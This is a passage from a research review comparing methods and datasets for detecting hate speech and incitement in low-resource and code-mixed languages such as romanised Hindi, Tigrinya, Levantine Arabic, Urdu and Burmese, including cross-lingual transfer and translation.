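The embeddings in Palakodety's method handle spelling variants better because the software builds each word's vector partly from the short strings of letters within it. "Aman" and "amaan" share most of those strings, so their vectors tend to be close together. In Palakodety and colleagues' project on the Rohingya, the same technique handled "bhudists" for "Buddhists". But words with similar spellings don't always have similar meanings, especially short words, where changing one letter can make a different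 word.

### Measuring how mixed a comment is

The Code Mixing Index (CMI) gives the share of a comment's words that are outside its main language. It leaves out neutral words, such as names and numbers, which belong to no particular language:

CMI = (words in all languages − words in the main language) / (total words − neutral words)

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues calculate the index for a 15-word comment. It begins "bilkul sahi baat kahi aapne imran khan saab", which tells Imran Khan that he has spoken the absolute truth, and continues "please please no more war only peace". Seven words are English, six are Hindi, and two ("imran" and "khan") are neutral. The index is therefore (7 + 6 − 7) / (15 − 2) = 6/13, or 0.46.

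A comment in one language scores 0, and a comment in two languages can score at most 0.5. The index doesn't measure how often the writer switches languages. The example switches once, but the same words with the languages alternating would also score 0.46 and be much harder to process.

To compute the index, a program has to identify the language of each word. The researchers treated every word as a one-word comment and labelled it English or Hindi, depending on which language's centre was nearer. If the distances to the two centres differed by no more than a tenth of the distance between the centres, they called the word neutral. The neutral words included names such as "Modi" and "Pakistan", and also "he", which is a pronoun in English and the verb "is" in romanised Hindi.

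On 300 comments that people had labelled word by word, the program labelled 88.8% of the words correctly. Most of its errors involved neutral words, of which it identified only 60%. It confused English with Hindi in about 2% of all words. In the whole collection, 36,969 comments, or about 2% of those in English and romanised Hindi, had an estimated code-mixing index of at least 0.4, which indicates a nearly even mixture. Lighter mixing was more common, and a sample of the romanised Hindi comments had an average index of 0.10.

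### A bridge from English to romanised Hindi

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues had a hope-speech classifier that they had trained only on English comments, and more than a million comments in romanised Hindi that it couldn't read. They used the evenly mixed comments to get from one language to the other. They assumed that a short comment usually expresses one attitude throughout, so if its English half asks for peace, its Hindi half probably does too. The procedure has five steps:

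1. Collect the comments with an estimated index of at least 0.4.
2. Run the English classifier on them. It flagged 199.
3. Delete every word that isn't Hindi from the flagged comments.
4. For each remaining Hindi fragment, find the five most similar comments among those in romanised Hindi, using comment embeddings.
5. Have people read the results and keep the hope speech.

The third step is imprecise. In one comment, the program deleted "waste" from the phrase "khuda ke waste" ("for God's sake") because it is also an English word. It was still clear from the remaining text that the writer wanted peace and not war, which was enough for the search.

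Hope speech made up 18.59% of the comments from the bridge, roughly ten times the 1.8% in a random sample of 1,000 romanised Hindi comments. The random sample contained only 18 hope speech comments, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from sevenfold to sixteenfold. The share rose to 21.88% when people also checked the classifier's 199 choices after the second step and removed the mistakes.

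Skipping the third step, which deletes the English, gave higher figures: 26.93% without the extra check and 31.68% with it. But the search then mostly returned other code-mixed comments, with an average index of 0.43, compared with 0.05 when the English was deleted. The lower figures, obtained with the third step, are therefore more relevant for anyone who wants comments from people who write only in Hindi.

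The gain is large, but people still had to reject four out of five results by hand. The bridge retrieved five neighbours for each of 199 fragments, or 995 comments, of which about 185 were hope speech. If 1.8% of the million romanised Hindi comments are hope speech, there were about 18,600 to find, so the bridge found only about 1% of them. It is a good way to collect the first examples for a Hindi classifier, but it finds too little to replace one.

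Nobody seems to have tried the bridge on incitement. It would need an English incitement classifier to start from, and the assumption that a comment expresses the same attitude in both languages may be less safe for incitement. People who tweet in both English and Hindi tend to prefer Hindi for negative opinions, so someone could write "we want peace" in English for foreign readers and add in Hindi that the other side must be punished first.

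### Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo

Ethiopia's recent wars have involved speakers of all three languages. Amharic has by far the most data. *EthioLLM* (Tonja, Azime and colleagues, 2024) pooled about 52,000 entries from earlier Amharic hate-speech datasets and used 12,800 entries for Oromo. Each of the pooled studies had its own guidelines, so the same comment might be labelled differently depending on who collected it.

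The three languages also differ in the amount of ordinary text available for pretraining. Tonja and colleagues gathered about 154 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Amharic, 28 million of Tigrinya and 22 million of Oromo. Oromo has about 37 million speakers and Amharic 57 million, so the gap in text is far larger than the gap in speakers.

*AfriHate* has about 5,000 labelled tweets in each of the three languages. Muhammad and colleagues recruited native speakers, who marked each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral and named the target of the hateful ones. Among the hateful Tigrinya tweets, annotators marked politics as a target in about three quarters and ethnicity in about a fifth. Politics and ethnicity can be hard to separate, as the annotators of the Amharic tweets described earlier found.

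Annotators agreed less on the Tigrinya tweets, with a kappa of 0.46, than on the Amharic and Oromo tweets, which both had a kappa of 0.63. Muhammad and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes guessers choose each label equally often, so with three labels, 0.46 means that two annotators gave a Tigrinya tweet the same label about 64% of the time.

Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, used Tigrinya comments from YouTube, which is more popular than Twitter in Eritrea and Ethiopia. About 64% of the 4.1 million comments they collected contained romanised text, with improvised spellings. The Tigrinya tweets in *AfriHate* are in the Ge'ez script only. If a classifier were trained on those tweets, most of the comments under a Tigrinya news video might therefore contain a script missing from its training data.

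Gaim and colleagues' labelled set has 13,717 comments, about 30% of them in Latin letters or a mixture of scripts. To find varied examples, they started with a short list of words, including insults, party names and religious terms, and expanded it to 8,728 words using word embeddings. They then chose comments containing those words and added 5,000 random ones to the pool. Nine native speakers labelled each comment as abusive or not and marked its topic and sentiment. Their agreement on the abuse labels was 0.76 (kappa).

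The topic labels are less reliable. Comments about religion make up 17% of the test set but 2% of the training set. One person labelled each training comment, while several people labelled each test comment and outside experts settled disagreements. The single annotators may have missed much of the religious content, but how the team chose the test comments could also explain part of the difference.

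None of these datasets labels incitement. The intensity ratings of Amharic tweets described earlier come closest, and they cover the last part of the war in Tigray. *AfriHate* includes tweets from 2012 to 2023, so some must date from the war, but the team didn't select them for that. There seems to be no labelled set of Tigrinya or Oromo comments about the fighting.

### Levantine and Sudanese Arabic

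Arabic has more labelled data than any Ethiopian language, but Arabic speakers write on social media largely in dialect. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) notes that many available datasets cover either formal Arabic or a single dialect. The dialects differ widely. Alzamzami and El Saddik (2023), in *Content-Localization Based System for Analyzing Sentiment and Hate Behaviors*, cite a comparison of city dialects that found an average similarity of 25.8%.

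People in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories speak Levantine Arabic. Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*, found only one public hate-speech dataset for it, a collection of tweets called L-HSAB. Its makers had searched for the names of Lebanese politicians, and the politician Gebran Bassil appears in it more than 1,000 times.

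A political word can be more inflammatory in one country than in its neighbour. *Za'ran*, meaning thugs, is a strong insult in Lebanon and a milder one in Syria. *Shabbiha*, the name for militias that fought for the Assad government, is loaded in Syria but may mean little to a Lebanese reader. A classifier trained on Lebanese tweets has probably seen few examples of *shabbiha* used as a threat, so it may miss them. Classifiers can also make the opposite error. Meta's systems have often removed posts in which people used *shaheed*, or martyr, to honour their dead.

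Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models trained on L-HSAB would miss hate in the other Levantine countries and flag harmless comments there. This is very plausible but untested, because they trained and tested only within L-HSAB. There, a simple count of single words had an F1 of 0.72. Embeddings that they trained on about 22,000 words of Levantine text scored 0.44 at best, because that is far too little text to learn from. English embeddings scored almost zero. They present this as a warning about generic models, but it mostly shows that English embeddings contain few Arabic words.

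Larger Arabic collections don't fill the gap. *ArabDiscrim* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used word lists to gather 293,056 Facebook posts that discuss racism and discrimination. A news report about racism and a racist rant can both match such a list, and nobody labelled the posts as hateful or harmless. Most of the pages had administrators in Egypt (41%) or Saudi Arabia (22%), so Syria and Sudan can't have contributed much. The Gaza war collections in earlier sections are labelled for hope, bias or support for one side, so they can't replace incitement data either.

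Sudanese Arabic has about 32 million speakers. *A Deep CNN Architecture with Novel Pooling Layer* (2022) covers two Sudanese datasets, but their labels mark whether a text is positive or negative, which is of little use for detecting incitement. The dialect can also mislead readers of standard Arabic. For example, the Sudanese word for "today" literally means "night". The only labelled data from the present war seem to be the posts that Cheboi and colleagues' peacebuilders worked on.

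### Urdu

Pakistanis usually write Urdu in Nastaliq, a style of the Arabic script. Malik (2026), in *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu*, corrected and relabelled an older set of 7,604 Facebook comments, changing 6.6% of the labels. MuRIL, the best of the four language models he tested, had a macro-F1 of 87.06%, about 5.5 points above the best older method.

This is a high score, but Malik also looked at which words the model relied on. Common slurs mattered most, but grammatical words with no offensive meaning also affected its output, as did political vocabulary typical of the Facebook pages that the comments came from. The model may therefore have learned that people on certain political pages tend to be rude. That would be useless or misleading in a new crisis with different politicians and pages.

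In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) labelled 3,197 Urdu tweets from 2024 and early 2025, which they found by searching for insults and a few positive words such as "hope". This makes the classes easier to tell apart than in real discussions, because the presence of a searched insult is a strong sign that a tweet is hateful.

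Both datasets contain general abuse, and there seems to be no labelled Urdu set about a conflict with India. Malik's dataset also excludes romanised Urdu, although most of the South Asian comments in Palakodety's sample were in Latin letters. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* lists a code-mixed set of 4,575 Hindi–English tweets, 1,529 of them hate speech, but these tweets aren't conflict data either.

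### Burmese and the Rohingya

More than 750,000 people, most of them Rohingya, fled Myanmar after the violence of August 2017. That year, local groups warned Facebook about posts urging Buddhists to take up arms against an expected Muslim attack, and about similar posts addressed to Muslims. Few conflicts give researchers a stronger reason to build an incitement classifier, but very little data is available.

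In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) worked with eight native Burmese speakers in Myanmar before the 2020 election to collect 226 hateful Facebook posts. A test set containing a fifth of those would have about 45 posts, so each one the classifier missed would cut recall by more than two percentage points.

Burmese is also hard to process. A program has to infer where words begin and end before it can count them, and linguists have no settled rule for what counts as a Burmese word. Many people in Myanmar type with Zawgyi, a font with its own non-standard way of encoding letters. The same sentence can look identical in Zawgyi and standard Unicode but be stored as different codes, so a program trained on one needs a converter to process the other.

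Nkemelu and colleagues couldn't share their posts because of the terms of CrowdTangle, the Facebook tool they used to collect them. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, so another team can't repeat the search in the same way. They did publish their procedure, which may be more useful than the 226 posts would have been.

The Rohingya project by Palakodety and colleagues is larger, with 263,482 YouTube comments, but it doesn't help with Burmese. The team labelled only English comments, and the other languages it identified included Hindi, Bengali, Malay and Arabic but not Burmese. The classifier detects support for the Rohingya, mostly from people abroad, and can't find calls to attack them in Burmese, the language of the people who might do so.

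The classifier did handle one comment that the authors think a Rohingya user wrote. The writer asked for citizenship and human rights in English with many spelling mistakes ("vi want full human rights in arakan"), and the classifier still marked the comment as supportive with high confidence. Software easily misreads people who write in a second language, so this is encouraging, though it is a single comment.

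### Translation

The quickest remedy is to translate everything into English and use an English classifier. Usman and colleagues used Google Translate to combine their English, Urdu and Spanish tweets into a common dataset. Their best model on the Urdu tweets, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a macro-F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a support vector machine, an older method. A joint model for all three languages reached 0.88, but that figure includes the English and Spanish tweets, so it doesn't show how much translation helped with Urdu.

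Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity warn that translation can strip out cultural meaning and lead platforms to misread minorities or censor them too heavily. In a war, that meaning can be lost completely, as a correct English translation of the Sudanese term for "the wonderful ones" would look like praise to any classifier. Translation also needs a program that can process the original, so the same problems with dialect and spelling arise.

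### Localised synthetic data

A team can translate the training data instead of the comments. Alzamzami and El Saddik translated English tweets already labelled for hate speech into Levantine and Gulf Arabic. In a process they call localisation, they used translation models they had trained on informal conversation, so that idioms, abbreviations and emojis came out as people in the region would write them. For example, an Arabic word that means "friend" in the Gulf means "boyfriend" in Lebanon, so ignoring the dialect could change a tweet's meaning. They then trained a classifier for each dialect on the translated tweets and report that both identified hate accurately on real data.

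The approach costs much less than labelling thousands of Arabic tweets, but it translates the examples without changing the disputes they refer to. An American insult about immigrants, even in perfect Damascus Arabic, teaches a classifier nothing about *shabbiha*. Khondoker and colleagues' attempt to paraphrase Bengali comments automatically also shows how easily software can add or remove violence. Synthetic data are probably most useful for teaching a model the general forms of abuse and threat in a dialect, before it learns from a smaller set of real local comments.

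### Active sampling

In the Rohingya project, searching for the nearest neighbours of a few examples roughly tripled the share of supportive comments. Searching by user produced a similar gain. The team took the people who had posted the classifier's ten highest-scoring comments, found others who wrote in a similar way, and sampled 300 comments from this second group. Of these, 35% were supportive.

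The bridge to romanised Hindi raised the yield tenfold, but from a much lower starting point. These gains are worth having in any language because the method needs only a few labelled examples. However, it favours comments that resemble those examples, so it could miss a call for violence in a new idiom. Gaim and colleagues' broad word list is a partial answer, since it gave their sample a vocabulary about twice as varied as that of a random sample.

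### Few-shot prompting

In few-shot prompting, a large language model gets instructions and a handful of labelled examples ("shots") but no further training. For each *AfriHate* language, Muhammad and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model in the table, AfroXLMR-76L, was trained on the labelled tweets in all 15 languages at once. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent.

| | Amharic | Oromo | Tigrinya |
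|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled tweets | 4,958 | 5,032 | 5,072 |
| Share labelled hateful | 45% | 46% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| GPT-4o, 5 shots | 67 | 71 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, 20 shots | 68 | 72 | 60 |

Most of the improvement came from the first five examples in the prompt. For Oromo, they raised GPT-4o's score by 11 points, and the next fifteen added one more. A five-example prompt is practical in the first week of a war, because a few fluent speakers could write good examples in an hour. The fine-tuned model was still better in all three languages, by 18 points in Tigrinya. All the scores come from tweets, about half of which are hateful, so they can't be used to predict performance on ordinary comments.

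Fine-tuning did badly in Yoruba and Algerian Arabic, where data were scarce. The Yoruba data contain only 150 hateful tweets, and a model fine-tuned on them alone had an F1 of 7% on the hateful class, against 53% for GPT-4o with 20 shots. In Algerian Arabic, with 716 training tweets, fine-tuning scored 27% and GPT-4o 71%. But a shortage of hateful examples doesn't always favour prompting. Hausa has only 343, and there fine-tuning beat GPT-4o by 80% to 41%. GPT-4o may be weaker in Hausa.

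Gaim and colleagues' study comes closest to a recent test of large language models on mixed scripts. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and two small open models Tigrinya comments written in Ge'ez script, Latin script or a mix of the two, and told the models that the language was Tigrinya. Small models that the team fine-tuned to predict abuse, topic and sentiment together reached up to 86% accuracy on abuse, about seven points more than the large commercial models. Half of the 900 test comments were abusive, so random guessing would score about 50%.

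GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from February 2025. Much stronger models have replaced both, so the seven-point gap may well have closed. This would be easy to check, because Gaim and colleagues have published their data and a current model could label 900 comments in minutes. The Ge'ez, romanised and mixed comments would be worth scoring separately, since an average over all three can hide failure on one of them. A comparable test for incitement would first need people to label code-mixed comments from an actual conflict. The 36,969 that KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found in the 2019 collection would be an obvious place to start.

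## Does a classifier trained in one language work in another?

For general hate speech, a classifier trained in a closely related language can do about as well as one trained in the target language, but one trained in a distant language may do no better than guessing. Nobody seems to have tested this for incitement. Labelled data seldom exist in the languages of a new war, so researchers often fall back on English. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* covers only English messages, although it says that much of the Telegram content about the conflict is in Arabic.

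The usual method is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which a team fine-tunes a multilingual model on labelled comments in one language and runs it on comments in another, without any labelled examples from the second language. Before fine-tuning, the model already represents "vermin" and its translations in similar ways, so what it learns about the word in one language partly carries over to others.

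### Fourteen languages tested against each other

Bokaei and colleagues took existing hate-speech datasets in European languages (English, French, German and Spanish), Middle Eastern languages (Arabic, Persian and Turkish), South and Southeast Asian languages (Bengali, Hindi, Urdu, Indonesian and Malay), and Chinese and Korean. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to make 14 classifiers, and ran each one on every test set. They limited each training set to about 9,000 posts, half of them hateful, so that English and German wouldn't look better just because they have more data. Some languages fell well short of that limit, including Persian, which had only 1,002 hateful training posts.

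The result is a grid of 196 scores, with training languages as columns and test languages as rows. The 14 scores on the diagonal measure how well each classifier does in the language it was trained on, and the other 182 measure transfer. Someone with no labelled Hindi comments could read along the Hindi row to find which other training language works best.

The classifiers had macro-F1 scores of 96% for English, 91% for Arabic, 85% for Hindi and 75% for Korean when tested in the language they were trained on. The table compares some of the transfer scores with the scores of a classifier trained on the test language and the same LLaMA model given written instructions but no labelled posts.

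| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer | Trained on the test language | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 | 70 |
| Arabic | Persian | 80 | 80 | 45 |
| Indonesian | Malay | 78 | 78 | 51 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 | 76 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 | 74 |
| Turkish | Arabic | 58 | 91 | 72 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 | 74 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 | 72 |

Half the posts in the German and Arabic test sets are hateful, so random guessing would score about 50, and giving every post the same label would score about 33. The scores of 42 and 38 are therefore worse than random guessing, and those classifiers probably gave nearly every post the same label. The untrained model did much better, so a team that fine-tunes on the wrong language can end up with a worse model than it started with. Training on English, the usual source language, helped little even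 with other European languages. It scored two points higher than plain instructions in French and five points lower in German.

Transfer also depends on which of the two languages the classifier is trained on. A classifier trained on Arabic scored 80 on Persian, but one trained on Persian scored only 63 on Arabic. Similarly, a classifier trained on Indonesian scored 78 on Malay, but one trained on Malay scored 63 on Indonesian. This is probably because the Persian and Malay datasets contain few hateful posts.

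The paper says that models trained on Arabic or Indonesian beat the Persian model on Persian, but their published scores are 80 and 79, against 80 for the Persian model, so at best they tied. Two smaller models from Google's Gemma family produced the same broad groups of languages, but the scores for individual language pairs changed a lot. Training on English and testing on Korean, for example, scored 73 with LLaMA but 53 and 57 with the Gemma models. A team choosing a training language shouldn't rely on a single score from the grid.

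### Pooling every language, or only the related ones

A team could also train on several languages at once. Bokaei and colleagues tried this in three ways. They first merged all 14 training sets, then merged equal samples of 2,000 posts from each language, and finally merged only groups of languages that had transferred well to each other. They found five groups by inspecting the grid:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
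- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

| Tested on | Own language only | All 14 merged | Equal samples merged | Related group merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
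| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Average of all 14 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Merging all the data lowered the score for Hindi by 12 points and for Persian by 16, while seven languages, including English and Spanish, gained a little. Adding the other languages must have caused the drop for Persian. Persian supplied only about 2% of the merged posts, but its score still fell by 13 points with the equal samples, which included nearly all the hateful Persian posts. The datasets use different definitions of hate, so the model may have learned rules from the merged data that were wrong for Persian.

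Merging related languages helped in most cases, with gains of five points for Hindi and three for Persian. The paper reports an average gain of 5.62 points, but the scores in its table give 2.9, which is closer to the average gains of 2.4 and 2.1 with the Gemma models.

A gain of three points is small on a test set of 230 Persian posts, about seven posts. The reported margins of error come from repeating the training five times, so they don't account for chance in which posts ended up in the test set. The researchers also chose the groups using the same test scores they then tried to improve. They acknowledge that this confirms a pattern in their data and doesn't predict what would happen with a new language.

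To check the groups, the researchers removed one language at a time from the training data and tested the model on that language. The results are hard to believe. A model trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian reportedly scored 93 on Arabic, two points more than the model trained on Arabic itself. In the Gemma tests, no model trained on only one of those three languages scored above 71 on Arabic. For all four languages in this group, the scores without the language's own data are identical to the scores with it. The removed language may have stayed in the training data by mistake.

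The check on Urdu, Hindi and Bengali has a different problem, which is that its baselines are 80 for Hindi and 70 for Bengali, while the main results give 85 and 79. Measured against the main results, the model trained without Hindi data scored two points below the Hindi model, and the one trained without Bengali data scored six points below the Bengali model. Someone should repeat these checks before a team relies on a group of related languages to replace missing data.

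### Why some pairs of languages work

The researchers measured three things for each pair of languages that might explain how well transfer worked:

- **Linguistic similarity:** they described each language by a list of grammatical and family features, and measured how closely two lists matched. Indonesian and Malay scored 0.92, and Turkish and Korean 0.43.
- **Overlap in time:** they divided the years that both datasets covered by the years that either covered. The Turkish tweets run from 2016 to 2023 and the Persian ones from 2020 to 2022, which gives 2/7, or 0.29.
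- **Difference in size:** they took the difference between the logarithms of the numbers of hateful training posts. For Turkish and Persian, this is ln(4,505) − ln(1,002), or 1.5.

They then calculated how closely the ranking of pairs on each measure matched the ranking by transfer score, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.46 for linguistic similarity, 0.35 for overlap in time, and −0.19 for difference in size, meaning that datasets of similar size transferred slightly better.

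The researchers calculated three separate correlations rather than a regression that included all three factors, so they can't separate effects that occur together. English, French, Spanish and German are similar languages, and their datasets cover the same years. One research team compiled all four datasets, and the English and French ones share the same labels and definition of hate. Any of these facts could explain why the four languages form a group. Similarity also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, since the square of its correlation is about 0.21.

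Classifiers transferred well between some unrelated languages, such as Arabic and Persian, or Indonesian and Persian. Bokaei and colleagues read examples by hand and suggest that shared culture may explain such cases, though they call this a hypothesis because they did not measure culture. The Arabic model caught a Persian tweet complaining that a professor who drinks wine and chases women still teaches at an Islamic university. The complaint relies on a religious standard that Arabic speakers would recognise. Indonesian and Malay users share proverbs and use "dog" and "devil" as insults.

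Earlier work fits the hypothesis. Zhou, Cabello and colleagues (2023), whom Bokaei and colleagues cite, found that Korean training data could work better than English data for Chinese, even though Korean and Chinese are unrelated. Gemma also scored higher on Chinese when trained on Korean (68 and 71) than when trained on English (55 and 59).

Shared topics are another possible explanation. Bokaei and colleagues' model trained on Spanish recognised crude insults to Chinese feminists but missed a post that used an eighth-century emperor's downfall to belittle women. The Korean-trained model did much better on posts of this kind. If the Korean data also contain many insults to women, its advantage may come from training on the same target rather than from a shared culture.

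Some of the successes are also doubtful. One of the Malay posts counted as correctly flagged by the Indonesian model complains about cars squeezing motorcycles on the road. A Hindi post, also counted as a success, mocks politicians who build temples and mosques when people need help. Few definitions of hate speech would cover either post, and a moderator would call both flags false alarms.

### Swear words that mislead a foreign classifier

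Transfer also varies with the target of the hate. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) used tweets in English, Italian and Spanish to test mBERT, an early multilingual language model, separately on hate against immigrants and hate against women.

For hate against immigrants, transfer worked fairly well. On Italian tweets, a model trained on Spanish had a macro-F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for one trained on Italian. On English tweets, the models trained on Italian and Spanish scored 0.64 and 0.60, while the model trained on English scored 0.37. The English model relied too much on hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the dataset's makers had used to find tweets. A classifier trained in another language can therefore do better than a local one when the local training data are bad.

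Transfer mostly failed for hate against women. On Italian tweets, the model trained on Italian scored 0.81, the one trained on English 0.45, and the one trained on Spanish 0.34. Nozza traced much of the failure to vulgar exclamations. Italians use *porca puttana*, which literally insults a woman, roughly as English speakers use "bloody hell". The expression appeared in 276 Italian test tweets, none of them hateful, and a model trained on both English and Spanish labeled all of them hateful. The Italian model classified these exclamations almost perfectly.

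Adding a random 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, was enough to raise the score of the model trained on English and Spanish from 0.44 to 0.66. A similar addition for Spanish raised the score from 0.60 to 0.70. The makers searched for tweets with such expressions, so the data contains unusually many of them. A few examples of the right kind would therefore help more here than in most collections.

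In a war, the words that mislead a classifier may be ones that sound like threats. Suppose Tessians say "may your house burn" to a friend who tells a bad joke. A classifier trained on Arlandic comments would probably flag the remark. After a month of fighting, though, some Tessians might start to mean it literally. A few dozen labelled Tessian comments could teach the classifier the usual meaning, but someone would have to update them if the meaning changed.

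Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic, concluding in *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers can transfer well to a language without labelled examples. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nozza, who also got good results for hate speech against one kind of target.

### Translating instead

Another option besides a multilingual classifier is to translate each comment into English and use an English classifier. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, compared the two approaches on datasets in 17 languages, including Amharic, Hebrew, Levantine Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian. The datasets cover toxicity and hate speech in general, not conflict.

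Translation had a higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages than classifiers that could process the language but were trained on a different kind of data, which is the usual situation for a team in a new war. Compared with classifiers trained on data from the same dataset as the test, translation still had a higher AUC in three of seven languages.

These results compare the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best direct classifier, both chosen after the team saw the scores. This favours translation, because it had more combinations to choose from. But its advantage is probably real, because translation also did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same multilingual classifier for both methods.

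Translation helped most in languages that already have plenty of text online. The amount of text was estimated from a large web collection, which has about 605 million documents in Russian, 48 million in Ukrainian and 280,000 in Amharic. Comments about a conflict in Ethiopia would therefore be harder to classify than comments about the war in Ukraine, even if they were equally explicit.

Some translation models also refuse to translate the worst comments. Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, refused to translate part of the toxic text. After researchers further trained it on translation, refusals fell in every language, and people who checked a sample found none. This training improved detection mainly in languages with a lot of available text and could reduce accuracy in the others. A team monitoring a war should count refusals separately, because comments that the model refuses to translate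 never reach the classifier.

Bell and colleagues also used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to classify the comments directly. In six of the seven languages with the least text, it did worse than a small English classifier given translations. Much stronger models are available now, so this result may already be out of date.

A team can also translate the training data once instead of translating every comment. Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues (2024) compared this with other methods in *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian*, using 1,000 Ukrainian tweets, half of them toxic, that crowd workers had labelled.

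| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Instructions only (Mistral, an open model from 2023) | 0.52 |
| Multilingual model trained on English, with a Ukrainian add-on | 0.53 |
| Each tweet translated into English for an English classifier | 0.65 |
| Training on 24,616 English comments translated into Ukrainian | 0.67 |
| Training on 3,000 labelled Ukrainian tweets | 0.99 |

Both translation methods beat direct transfer, but training on a much smaller set of real Ukrainian tweets beat them by more than 30 points. The 0.99 score is so high because the team defined toxicity as obscene language, and a model can learn a list of swear words quickly. Under this definition, a comment that calls for shelling a city without using obscenities isn't toxic. The result shows that local data are valuable, but not how well any of these methods would detect incitement.

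Translation can also remove the features a classifier needs. *Cross-lingual Text Classification Transfer* (Dementieva, Khylenko and Groh, 2024), a companion study, tested the same methods on telling formal from informal Ukrainian. The model trained on translated data had an accuracy of 50% on a test set that was half formal, and its scores match those of a program that gives every sentence the same label. Dementieva and her colleagues suspect that the translation software removed the differences in tone. Mistral, given only instructions, got 94% right.

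A call to "burn their villages" should translate as well as an obscenity does. Sarcasm and veiled threats depend on tone, so they are more like the formality test. Usman and colleagues provide a little evidence about explicit abuse. They translated 510 tweets into English and had their English, Urdu and Spanish annotators label them all. Agreement between the groups (kappa) was 0.79, about as high as within each group, but the team counted plain insults as hateful, and those are easy to recognise in any language.

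### Would the results hold for comments about a war?

None of the 14 datasets in Bokaei and colleagues' study is about a war, and most of the test sets have the artificial balance described earlier. The labels are also a problem, because the researchers counted every label except "hate" as non-hate. The Hindi dataset has a separate "hostile" label, and the Persian one has a "violence" label. If a Persian annotator had marked a call to attack a town only as violence, the model would have been trained to classify it as non-hate.

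Definitions of hate also treat violence differently across languages. The Turkish definition includes inciting violence against people because of an identifying trait, so a Turkish call to attack an ethnic group would count. The Malay definition mentions only attacks on a group's dignity. A classifier could transfer badly between two languages because their annotators followed different rules about threats, and the grid would not show that this was the cause. A team studying incitement would have to return to the original labels and put the violent posts in the positive class.

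Bokaei and colleagues noticed that detection of crude, emotionally extreme hate speech transferred even between languages in different groups. For example, a model trained on Persian flagged a French comment telling members of a "filthy race" that they could die. Open calls for killing may therefore transfer better than average hate speech, but local euphemisms, such as the Sudanese "wonderful ones", probably won't.

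### Between the languages of two warring sides

Transfer between the languages of opposing sides would be especially useful, because one side of a war often has far more labelled data than the other. Vanetik, Litvak and colleagues (2022) test this most directly in *Offensive language detection in Hebrew*. They used 5,217 Hebrew Facebook comments, some from the pages of Israeli politicians, and 9,000 Arabic tweets found by searching for offensive words. They also trained on 13,240 English tweets to see whether a related language helps more than a well-resourced one. The data predate the war that began in October 2023, and the labels mark offensive language in general.

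The table shows the best F1 on the offensive class among the models tested. The last column gives the score for labeling every comment offensive.

| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on the other side's language | Trained on English | Every comment flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

A classifier trained on Arabic comments did barely better on Hebrew ones than flagging everything, so it would be almost no help to a moderator. It found 90% of the offensive Hebrew comments, but only 45% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about four out of five comments. The paper still recommends Arabic training data when the main worry is missing an offensive comment.

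A classifier trained on English worked much better on Hebrew than one trained on Arabic, even though Hebrew and Arabic are related. This is an exception to the pattern in the 14-language study. The reason may partly be that the team collected only Arabic tweets that matched a list of offensive words, and a model trained on those may learn little about ordinary conversation. Adding the Arabic data to the Hebrew data raised recall from 0.78 to 0.84 but left F1 about the same, at 0.78.

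Even on Arabic comments, the Arabic model sometimes made a mistake that would be common in a war, as when it flagged a harmless comment because of the word for "traitors".

Hindi and Urdu are the other obvious pair, as the main languages of rival states. Urdu to Hindi is the best transfer in the 14-language grid. Hindi to Urdu was much weaker on the Gemma models, at 67 and 71, against 85 and 88 for models trained on Urdu. Bokaei and colleagues think Urdu is a good source because its dataset is full of explicit slurs, while the Hindi dataset has more implied hate. Neither dataset concerns fighting between India and Pakistan, and many Urdu speakers are Indian, so the result doesn't test transfer between two sides of a conflict.

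No published study seems to have tested transfer between Russian and Ukrainian. The translation study covers both languages but pairs each only with English. Dementieva and her colleagues suggest Polish or Croatian as better source languages than English for Ukrainian. They don't mention Russian, which is also a close relative and has far more text online.

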